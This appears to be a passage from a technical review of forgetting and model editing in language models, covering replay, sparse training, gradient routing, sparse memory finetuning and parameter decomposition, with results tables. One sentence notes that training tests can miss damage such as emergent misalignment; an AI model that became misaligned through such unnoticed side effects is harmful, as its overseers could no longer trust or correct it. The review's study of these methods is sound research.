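| Model and new task | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: average drop on other tasks | RL: gain on new task | RL: average drop on other tasks |
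|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

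Chen and colleagues also attribute RL's lower forgetting to training on the model's own current answers. Models trained with a simpler RL method learned less but forgot about as little. Removing the penalty on divergence from the original model made little difference, except when Llama learned to follow instructions. Models trained with SFT forgot much less when the researchers regenerated the training answers from the current model after each pass through the data.

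However, they report that divergence did not always predict forgetting. They also tried SFT on correct answers from the original model, and it caused considerably more forgetting than RL did at a similar gain. By Shenfeld and colleagues' reasoning, it should have caused little, because these answers form the closest distribution that solves the task. The model may have overfitted to a limited sample of its own answers, but the result shows that divergence does not yet fully explain forgetting.

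A simulation by Chen and colleagues connects this debate to shared parameters. They represented old and new knowledge as two bell curves and trained a model to cover the new one. When the model was a single bell curve, the same two parameters had to serve both, and reinforcement learning (RL) lost slightly more of the old curve than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) (0.70 against 0.64). When the model had a separate curve for each, SFT lost 0.12 of the old curve and RL left it largely intact. RL's advantage in this simulation therefore depended on parameters that could change separately.

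### Forgetting outside controlled experiments

Models that developers have released seem to forget less than these SFT results suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the versions developers had trained them from, using 12 public benchmarks. It tracked each question separately, because a model that forgets 10% of the answers and learns another 10% keeps the same average score. It also corrected for lucky guesses.

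Forgetting after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, was low to moderate. It was highest for questions about culture and general knowledge, while maths improved. Training base models to reason step by step brought large gains in maths and logic, usually with little forgetting. Harmon and colleagues analysed SFT and RL together for reasoning because the two gave similar results. These findings suggest that careful SFT need not cause severe forgetting, though they don't refute the controlled comparisons, since developers vary the data, the amount of training and much else at the same time.

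A wrong answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that answered a question about a US president and then added code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

Evidence on model size is mixed. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models tended to forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT experiment on chemistry questions with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They found the same trade-off at each size, although the larger models started with better general abilities.

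### Replaying old data

Engineers can bring old behaviours back into the loss by mixing earlier training data with the new data, a method called replay. Bethune and colleagues measured how much old data this takes by fine-tuning models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, in 1,500 runs. They report, as a rule of thumb, that 1% old data in the mixture is enough to prevent forgetting.

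Their formula shows that the benefit depends on the new material. It predicts that the loss on the original data rises by

$$A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $D$ is the amount of new text, $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ is the share of old data and the other letters are constants for each kind of text. Replay thus has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$. With 1% replay, the first term falls by a factor of about 2 for Wikipedia, 4 for scientific papers and 28 for maths exercises. That is a large saving for so little data, but some forgetting remains.

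Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that replay can use generated text instead of the original training data. They had a copy of the original model generate text, then penalised the new model for changing its predictions on that text. A network with two million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Ordinary training destroyed each earlier skill, while replay preserved all of them. When a 205-million-parameter model moved from general web text to maths, generated text worked nearly as well as real text. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, so limiting which weights could change did not prevent forgetting in that test.

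Replay failed when a model was nearly full. Marek and colleagues trained two copies of a six-million-parameter model, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. With replay, the first learned Spanish and kept its English, but the second could improve its Spanish only by losing English. At an estimated two to four bits of knowledge per parameter, a model of this size can store at most about three megabytes. The second model's loss of English looks like the real trade-off in the single-weight example. However, Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from model size and training rather than measuring it directly, and most of their models had 46 million parameters or fewer.

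Replay also uses computation that could go towards a larger model. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* trained models of up to six billion parameters on several languages in turn, with 100 billion tokens for each. Adding 25% replay was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but raising replay to 50% was not.

Replaying old data can even help a model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on general web text and then on a small amount of specialised text. When they mixed the best amount of general text into the second stage, the models learned as much as they would have from 1.87 times as many instruction-following examples without it. The factor was 1.49 for maths and 1.09 for code. In an eight-billion-parameter model, replay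 raised accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Sharing weights helps here, as when one mutation improves two traits.

The benefit of replay depends on when training on the specialised material begins. Kotha and Liang found that the benefit mostly disappeared when the first stage of training already included 75% of the specialised text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) likewise finds that later replay is no substitute for including specialised data from the start.

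### What the loss leaves out

Large language models are strong evidence that networks can learn many tasks together despite sharing weights. Developers have trained ever larger networks on mixtures of languages, subjects and tasks, and the networks' error has kept falling even though superposition is probably common in them. If each added behaviour slowed training as much as each added trait slows adaptation in Orr's formula, such general models would be extremely difficult to train.

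But joint training needs data or tests for everything it is meant to preserve. Natural selection doesn't need such a list, because it acts on the whole organism, and any trait that affects survival or reproduction counts. Gradient updates are better directed than mutations, which are blind, but the tests used in training are incomplete and can miss damage such as emergent misalignment. Selection has a similar weakness, because it can lose traits that would be useful only later. In the general model of evolution that Nichol and colleagues describe, fitness depends on the environment, so selection maintains resistance to a drug only when the drug is present, unless resistance also helps in some other way.

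Engineers who lack the original data can instead use examples that the base model generates. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing such examples with some of the base language model's published training data. But generated text mostly contains common behaviours. If a behaviour appears in one generated passage in a million, a sample of 100,000 passages has about a 10% chance of including it. Replay may still protect that behaviour if it depends on the same weights as common ones, but an engineer cannot confirm this without testing for it.

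## Can a network be trained so that its weights share less?

If fewer behaviours depended on each weight, a change meant for one behaviour would leave most others unchanged, including those nobody thought to test. Researchers have tried to train such networks by forcing most weights to zero, assigning specific knowledge to specific weights, and storing new facts in a large memory where each input uses only a small part.

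### Holding most weights at zero

In Clune and colleagues' evolved networks, a mild penalty on connections was enough to produce modules. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited connections much more strictly in small language models. After every training step, their procedure keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The limit tightens gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because each training step still updates it and the procedure keeps it if its new value is large enough.

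The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the task by itself. They attached an on-off switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the running vector. A switched-off node always outputs its average activation over the training text. An optimiser then set the switches to minimise the task's loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on, without changing any weights. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

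At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference may come from counting connections rather than neurons, since a sparse circuit can have far fewer connections even if it has just as many neurons. In a dense network, 20 neurons that feed 20 others have 400 nonzero weights between them, but in a sparse network they might have only 40.

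The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections, so 32 aren't used for this task and may contribute to other behaviours. The six channels that count nested brackets have 283 connections. Editing one of the nine connections should therefore have fewer side effects than editing a whole neuron.

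Two ablation tests support the claim that the circuits perform their tasks. The model could still do a task when the researchers fixed every node outside that task's circuit at its average activation, but it did much worse when they fixed only the circuit's few nodes. Disabling one task's circuit and measuring performance on the other 19 tasks would be a more direct test for side effects, but the main results do not include it.

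The circuits also helped predict errors. The bracket circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The complete sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Among models with the same total number of weights, including zeros, sparser ones had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made circuits smaller and predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

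Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply matrices in dense blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion without them, and scattered nonzero weights mostly require the slower method. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

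They therefore also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This can help researchers find useful directions in a dense model, but the dense model's weights remain as shared as before.

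Making only part of a network sparse may reduce its performance less than making all of it sparse. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that attention in transformers can become orders of magnitude sparser, which suggests that much of its computation is redundant. But sparse attention limits the exchange of information between tokens, which is different from limiting how many behaviours share a weight.

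### Are the circuits real?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, including the pair in which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ablated single weights. The sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense models' on two language tasks, but on a third this was true of only two sparse models. The circuits looked interpretable, but several checks suggested that they were unfaithful, meaning that they did not reflect how the complete model did the task.

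One check used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to follow a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning still found about 30 nodes that implemented it with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task, with "she" or "he" as the answer, took about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore create a mechanism by choosing what to remove, instead of finding one that the model already uses.

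Nodes could also function differently in a circuit than in the complete model. One node responded to female names in its circuit but to male names in the complete model. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the complete model it concentrated on the name.

Drori then pruned a model on sentences with two names of opposite genders, in which the final pronoun had to match the first name. A circuit can get these right by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, but that shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. The unpruned model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that were wrong on nearly every same-gender sentence.

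A normalisation step that rescales the running vector may be partly responsible. Pruning shortens the vector, so this step magnifies the small contribution of the remaining nodes. When Drori held the scale fixed, the circuits became larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation was not the whole problem.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. The criticism applies less directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects it made them less faithful. Even so, an engineer who relied on a pruned circuit might edit a node whose real function was different, and small circuits are weak evidence that behaviours share fewer weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's finding that sparse models have a higher share of describable weights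 is better evidence, because they removed one weight at a time from otherwise intact models.

### Assigning knowledge to chosen weights

An engineer can also decide before training which weights will learn what. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking part of the gradient. In the simplest form, an example $x$ changes weight $i$ by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w_i}$$

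where $m_i(x)$ is 1 if the weight may learn from that example and 0 if it may not. The whole network still takes part in the prediction. Cloud and colleagues block the gradient at chosen activations, which also alters the updates to earlier weights.

In one test, researchers trained a model with 303 million parameters and let the word "California" affect only one coordinate of the running vector in the middle layers. After training, that coordinate was also associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although the researchers had not restricted those words. They call this effect absorption. Once the chosen weights hold a useful feature, they also reduce the error on related examples, so training pushes other weights less strongly to learn it.

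Absorption helps when an engineer wants to remove knowledge from a network but has labelled only some of the relevant data. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, routed stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forest and tree stories were labelled, this removed more of the model's knowledge of them than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. But the model also became worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed. When all the forest and tree stories were labelled, leaving them out of training removed the knowledge most lastingly.

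The researchers then tried to remove hazardous biology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers and deleted those neurons after training. To repair the general damage this caused, they trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text. Finally, they trained it for up to 20 steps on two biology examples to see how easily the knowledge came back.

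| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise in loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| General web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deleting the chosen neurons at first hurt performance on general text more than on biology, so the rest of the network must have come to rely on them. The later difference shows that some of the biology was stored in those neurons, but a rise of 0.18 in loss means only about 20% higher perplexity.

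Routing can also separate behaviours. In a simple grid game, Cloud and colleagues trained one module to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, then used only the diamond module. With labels showing which target the player had reached in only 5% of the relevant cases, this module did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called selective gradient masking. Examples labelled as part of the unwanted subject update only the chosen weights. On examples labelled as harmless, training temporarily sets the chosen weights to zero, so the rest of the network has to learn to work without them. Uncertain examples train the whole network as usual.

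They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. For comparison, they trained one model without biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. At equal loss on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either comparison model, as intended. It needed about 6% more computation to reach a given loss on general knowledge.

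The removal also lasted well. To test this, Shilov and colleagues kept training each model on biology and measured how much text it needed to match the loss of a normally trained model.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts a finished model's representations of the subject | 13 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 |
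| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 |

By this measure, deleting the chosen weights was about as effective as never training on the subject. In separate tests on bilingual stories, less of the unwanted language leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Those models are far smaller than current commercial ones. Masking also led to a higher loss on the language to be kept than filtering the data did.

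Masking requires an engineer to choose the subjects before training. It may separate biology from history, but it does not separate one biological fact from another, as knowledge editing would require.

### Updating a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) separated knowledge more finely by replacing one MLP layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both trainable weights. For each token, each of four memory heads finds the 32 keys that best match the current activation and combines the values in those slots. Changing a slot's value can affect only inputs that retrieve that slot.

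Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, so the method looks for slots that the new material uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. It gives slot $i$ the score

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch retrieves the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and $b(i)$ is the number of those that retrieve it. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero, however often the new material retrieves it. For a slot that only nine of them use, the logarithm is 4.6. Training changes the values of the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves everything else alone.

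Lin and colleagues taught models 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested them on other general-knowledge questions.

| What training could change | Fall in score on other questions |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 71% |
| 500 memory slots at each step | 11% |

The memory model learned at least as many of the new facts as the others. This comparison alone cannot show that it forgot less because its weights shared less, since it also had a different design from the start and used plain gradient descent, while the others used AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The memory model still forgot less when all the methods used AdamW. When they all used plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less than before but also learned fewer facts.

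Comparisons within the memory model are more informative. Fine-tuning all of its weights caused severe forgetting, so the memory alone did not prevent it. The researchers also tried choosing the same number of slots by how often the new material used them, ignoring ordinary text. With enough slots, the model learned about as much this way, but it forgot more. Because both methods changed the same number of slots, this is good evidence that changing widely shared weights causes more side effects.

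It also helps explain why LoRA did poorly, since its added matrices are small but act on every token. The number of inputs a change can affect seems to matter more than the number of weights that change.

Even in this memory, facts share slots. The paraphrases of a fact and the question about it typically have 100 to 500 slots in common, although changing 25 was enough for some facts. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained language models and applies the method to them. It also reports little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning learned less and badly damaged mathematical reasoning. These results support the link between sharing and side effects for factual learning. Lin and colleagues did not test other kinds of learning, such as improving at programming, and they leave larger models to future work.

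### What it would cost to forbid overlap

Routing and memory layers leave superposition in the rest of the network. Removing it entirely would hurt performance more, as *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* explains. As in the toy networks, a layer of width $m$ without overlap holds only the $m$ most important features, so its loss depends on how much the dropped features matter. A layer with overlap can keep all the features, and its loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between two random directions averages $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies.

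Suppose that there are a million features and that a feature's importance is inversely proportional to its rank. Without overlap, a layer of width $m$ leaves a share of the total importance unrepresented that is close to

$$\frac{\ln(10^6/m)}{\ln 10^6+0.58}$$

At a width of 4,096, this is 38%. The table shows how quickly the loss falls as the layer widens. Each column is scaled so that its loss at a width of 1,024 is 1.

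| Width | Without overlap | With overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 16,384 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The difference depends on how many rare features matter. If a feature's importance fell with the square of its rank, the loss without overlap would also roughly halve with each doubling of the width. But the paper finds that four families of open language models come close to the rule for strong superposition, which suggests that they rely on overlap.

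A layer with 4,096 dimensions would have to be 244 times as wide to hold all million features without overlap. The number of entries in a dense weight matrix grows with the square of the width, so the matrix would have about 60,000 times as many. Most of them could be zero, which is why Gao and colleagues could widen their models without adding nonzero weights.

There might still be many nonzero weights. When Turner, Wu and Batson expanded their tiny transformer into virtual weights, the helpful ones alone outnumbered the model's original parameters. They suspect a better choice of features would need fewer of them. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes in their sparse models still served several tasks, and they suggest a little superposition might be fundamentally advantageous.

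### Does less sharing weaken generalisation?

A small example from Cloud and colleagues shows that separating weights can prevent related tasks from helping each other. They trained networks to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. A network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 learned a code that also worked well for 5 to 9, and vice versa.

The researchers then routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that encouraged each half to specialise. A new decoder using only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, because the separation had removed the transfer that ordinary training provided.

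This is desirable for removing dangerous knowledge, but it could make editing one fact even less likely to update the facts that follow from it. Gao and colleagues' results do not show how serious this problem is. Their sparser models made worse predictions, but this could be because the models had fewer features or because there was less transfer between features.

Some sharing also helped the separation. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with a design that sent labelled forest stories to one module and everything else to another. The modules never worked on the same story, so the general module learned about forests from the unlabelled stories, and removal failed unless every forest story was labelled. With routing, all the neurons took part in every prediction, which let the chosen neurons absorb related knowledge.

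Some abilities cannot be separated cleanly. Knowledge of general biology is useful for both medicine and biological weapons, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm another that depends on it, much as in vertical pleiotropy.

A better test of updating facts would be to teach the same new facts to a dense model and a memory model, then count how many answers implied by those facts changed correctly and how many unrelated answers stayed the same. Lin and colleagues tested the new facts and unrelated abilities, but not the implied answers.

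## Can a trained network be split into parts that are edited separately?

Sparse training and gradient routing shape a network while it learns, but many of the models engineers want to edit are already trained and dense. Several research groups have therefore tried to rewrite a trained model's weights as a sum of parts with narrower roles, so that engineers could change one part and leave the others alone. Some of the resulting edits are fairly precise, but others mostly affect things other than their target, because several parts can still respond to the same input.

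### From features to weights

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool behind the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, has an encoder that computes feature strengths $m_f$ from an activation vector $x$ and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from the matching directions $d_f$:

$$x \approx \sum_f m_f\, d_f$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct a network's activations accurately from a few active features. An engineer can look at the texts that activate a feature and find, for example, that it represents Harry Potter. But the SAE doesn't show which of the network's weights produce that feature or which later weights use it.

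Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, found a way to connect features to weights. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output columns, so an SAE trained on the layer's outputs can also split a single column into features. Their method, PISCES, uses this to erase a concept from a model.

PISCES first finds features that mostly raise or lower the scores of words related to the concept, and a person checks the list. It then runs every neuron's output column through the encoder and selects the columns in which one of these features is strong. It replaces the feature's strength in those columns with a negative number, rebuilds the columns and puts them back into the model.

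Suppose a column contains 3 units of a Harry Potter feature and 2 units of a train feature. PISCES might change the 3 to −2 and leave the train feature at 2, whereas deleting the whole neuron would remove both features.

The researchers erased 11 concepts from two models, one at a time. They tested each edited model on the concept, on similar subjects (such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter) and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They also fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept that did not contain the test answers, to see whether the knowledge came back. The table compares PISCES with MEMIT and with RMU, which disrupts a model's representations of a subject. All scores are percentages of the unedited model's score.

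| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased concept after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

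The 95% intervals are about ±5 points for similar subjects and less than ±2 for MMLU. On Gemma, PISCES did less damage than MEMIT and probably less than RMU. On Llama, its side effects were indistinguishable from RMU's, and its advantage was that less of the removed knowledge came back. PISCES still removed about an eighth of Llama's knowledge of similar subjects and a sixth of Gemma's.

### Objections to the features

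How well these edits work depends on the quality of the features. PISCES worked best for concepts such as baseball that had clear features of their own, and less well for uranium, which had none. Rebuilding a column also introduces a small error each time. The more features Gur-Arieh and colleagues selected for a concept, the lower the model's MMLU score tended to be (correlation −0.64 across the 11 concepts), probably because these errors accumulated.

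A deeper objection is that the features may reflect the tool more than the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that dictionary methods effectively train a wider replacement for part of the network, which can perform computations that the original could not. One symptom is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one general feature into several narrower ones. Their criticism mainly concerns transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, but researchers also choose the size of an SAE's dictionary.

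PISCES also edits only the MLP layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that a model stores part of its knowledge about a concept in its token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Their method, EMBER, finds directions shared by small groups of related tokens, such as "Harry" and "Hogwarts", and subtracts those directions from the tokens' embeddings. For each concept, it changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

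Adding EMBER to RMU on Gemma lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the erased concepts from 43.4% to 29.9% (guessing gives 25%) and raised accuracy on similar subjects from 72.4% to 80.8%. Editing more of the places that store a concept caused less damage elsewhere, possibly because RMU no longer had to change the MLP layers so aggressively.

In the same tests, Gemma's accuracy depended on the form of the questions. After RMU alone, it correctly answered only 7.3% of open questions about the erased concepts, but it chose the right answer far more often than chance when given four options. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured erasure with open questions, so their low scores may overstate how much knowledge PISCES removed.

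### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, r_c^{T} + \Delta$$

where each component $u_c r_c^{T}$ is a matrix of rank one and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. A component reads the input along the direction $r_c$ and writes along $u_c$, so it adds $(r_c\cdot x)\,u_c$ to the layer's output. The number of components can exceed the number of rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

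A matrix can be split in this way in endlessly many ways. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

All four matrices on the right have rank one, and the weights alone give no reason to prefer one split over the other. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) chooses between splits by testing which components the model needs on each input.

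A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives every component an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each token. An importance of 0 means that the model should produce the same output without that component. To test this, the method multiplies each component by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, which can weaken or remove a component with importance 0 but leaves one with importance 1 unchanged. Training penalises the resulting change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence.

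The predictions have to hold under every permitted combination of removals. Suppose one component adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unneeded components together would wrongly pass them. Removing only one changes the score by 3. There are too many combinations to check them all, so training uses some random ones and some that an optimiser chooses to damage the predictions as much as possible.

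Further penalties keep the importances low, so that each input needs few components, and discourage components that matter on many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty on frequent use partly because they saw signs that some components were themselves polysemantic, serving two unrelated computations depending on whether the input pointed along the read direction or against it. Two features that share one dimension in a toy network are distinguished by direction in the same way.

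In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method split the 24 weight matrices, but not the embeddings, into about 10,000 components in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, mattered for any given token. Some mattered on many more tokens than others. One that helps to predict closing brackets mattered on more than a quarter of all tokens, mostly punctuation and words such as "and" and "the".

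The split is only approximate. With all the components but without the remainder, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the components with an importance above zero raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Removing the worst combinations of supposedly unneeded components did far more harm. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for these combinations and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output had completely changed. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that full resistance to such attacks is desirable, because components that the input hardly uses each cause a little random interference, and the search can find a combination whose effects add up. The unneeded components are therefore separate for most practical purposes, but not completely.

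### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

To test whether the components allow precise edits, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as a colon followed by "o". They could not link every colon to "o", because colons have many other uses. But they found six components in one MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere.

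They edited one of the six, keeping its read direction $r_c$ and replacing what it writes:

$$W' = W - \left(u_c + \alpha\,\frac{e_o}{|e_o|}\right) r_c^{T}$$

Here $e_o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this component's reading $r_c\cdot x$ is negative on emoticons. If the reading is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited component adds 6 units in the direction of "o".

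They measured side effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, over two sets of tokens. The local measure covers the 20 tokens on either side of a token where the component matters. The global measure covers all tokens in a sample of the whole dataset except those where the component matters.

For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix, with a penalty for changing the predictions on surrounding tokens. At a given probability of "o", an adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer local side effects than the hand edit, but not fewer global ones. One trained on 947 examples had fewer of both.

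The hand edit therefore did worse than ordinary training once there was enough data. It was at a disadvantage because the researchers used the first simple edit they tried and did not optimise it to avoid side effects. But they call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated components. They also found the adapters' training examples by looking for tokens where the component mattered, so the adapters benefited from the decomposition too.

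The test counted the edit as successful if the model gave "o" a high probability on tokens where the edited component is active. This measure gives little information about how many emoticons the edit missed, and five other components also responded to emoticons. The result suggests that a decomposition can help an engineer find where to make a change, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by training an adapter whose read or write directions come from chosen components.

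### Components tied to activations

A more recent method combines features with weight components. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, call it activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). An encoder finds features in the running vector, as an SAE does, and each feature also acts as the switch for one weight component. The active components have to reproduce the output of the matrix:

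$$Wx \approx \sum_c g_c\,(r_c\cdot x)\,u_c$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active and 0 if it is not. The features must also reconstruct the running vector. Training can thus compare the components with the matrix's own output and does not have to trace their effects through every later layer, which makes the method easier to apply to larger models.

The main tests covered one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen3 8B. The split used about 25,000 components for GPT-2 and about 37,000 for each of the others. On average, 32 components were active at a time.

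To measure how well edits stayed on target, the researchers trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output. They picked one of its features as a target, found the components with the largest estimated effect on it, and subtracted between 1 and 50 of these from the weights. They then compared the feature strengths before and after the edit, on tokens where the target had been active. For a set $J$ of target features, with $\Delta f_i$ the change in feature $i$, the score is

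$$\text{localisation} = \frac{\sum_{i\in J}\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta f_i|}{\sum_{i\in J}\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta f_i| + \sum_{i\notin J}\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta f_i|}$$

A score of 1 means that only the targets changed. If the target changes by 2 units and all the other features together change by 38, the score is 0.05.

The table gives the scores for single targets with 95% intervals. The ratio in brackets compares each score with the result of deleting the same number of random components. The competing method, "transcoder", is a simpler version that uses the same vector as both the feature's detector and the component's read direction.

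| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.040 ± 0.005 (3.1 ± 0.5) | 0.013 ± 0.004 (2.7 ± 0.8) | 0.053 ± 0.006 (6.7 ± 0.9) |
| Transcoder | 0.049 ± 0.010 (3.0 ± 0.7) | 0.012 ± 0.004 (4.3 ± 1.1) | 0.050 ± 0.005 (2.5 ± 0.4) |
| VPD | 0.017 ± 0.002 (0.9 ± 0.2) | 0.004 ± 0.001 (0.5 ± 0.1) | 0.020 ± 0.003 (0.9 ± 0.2) |

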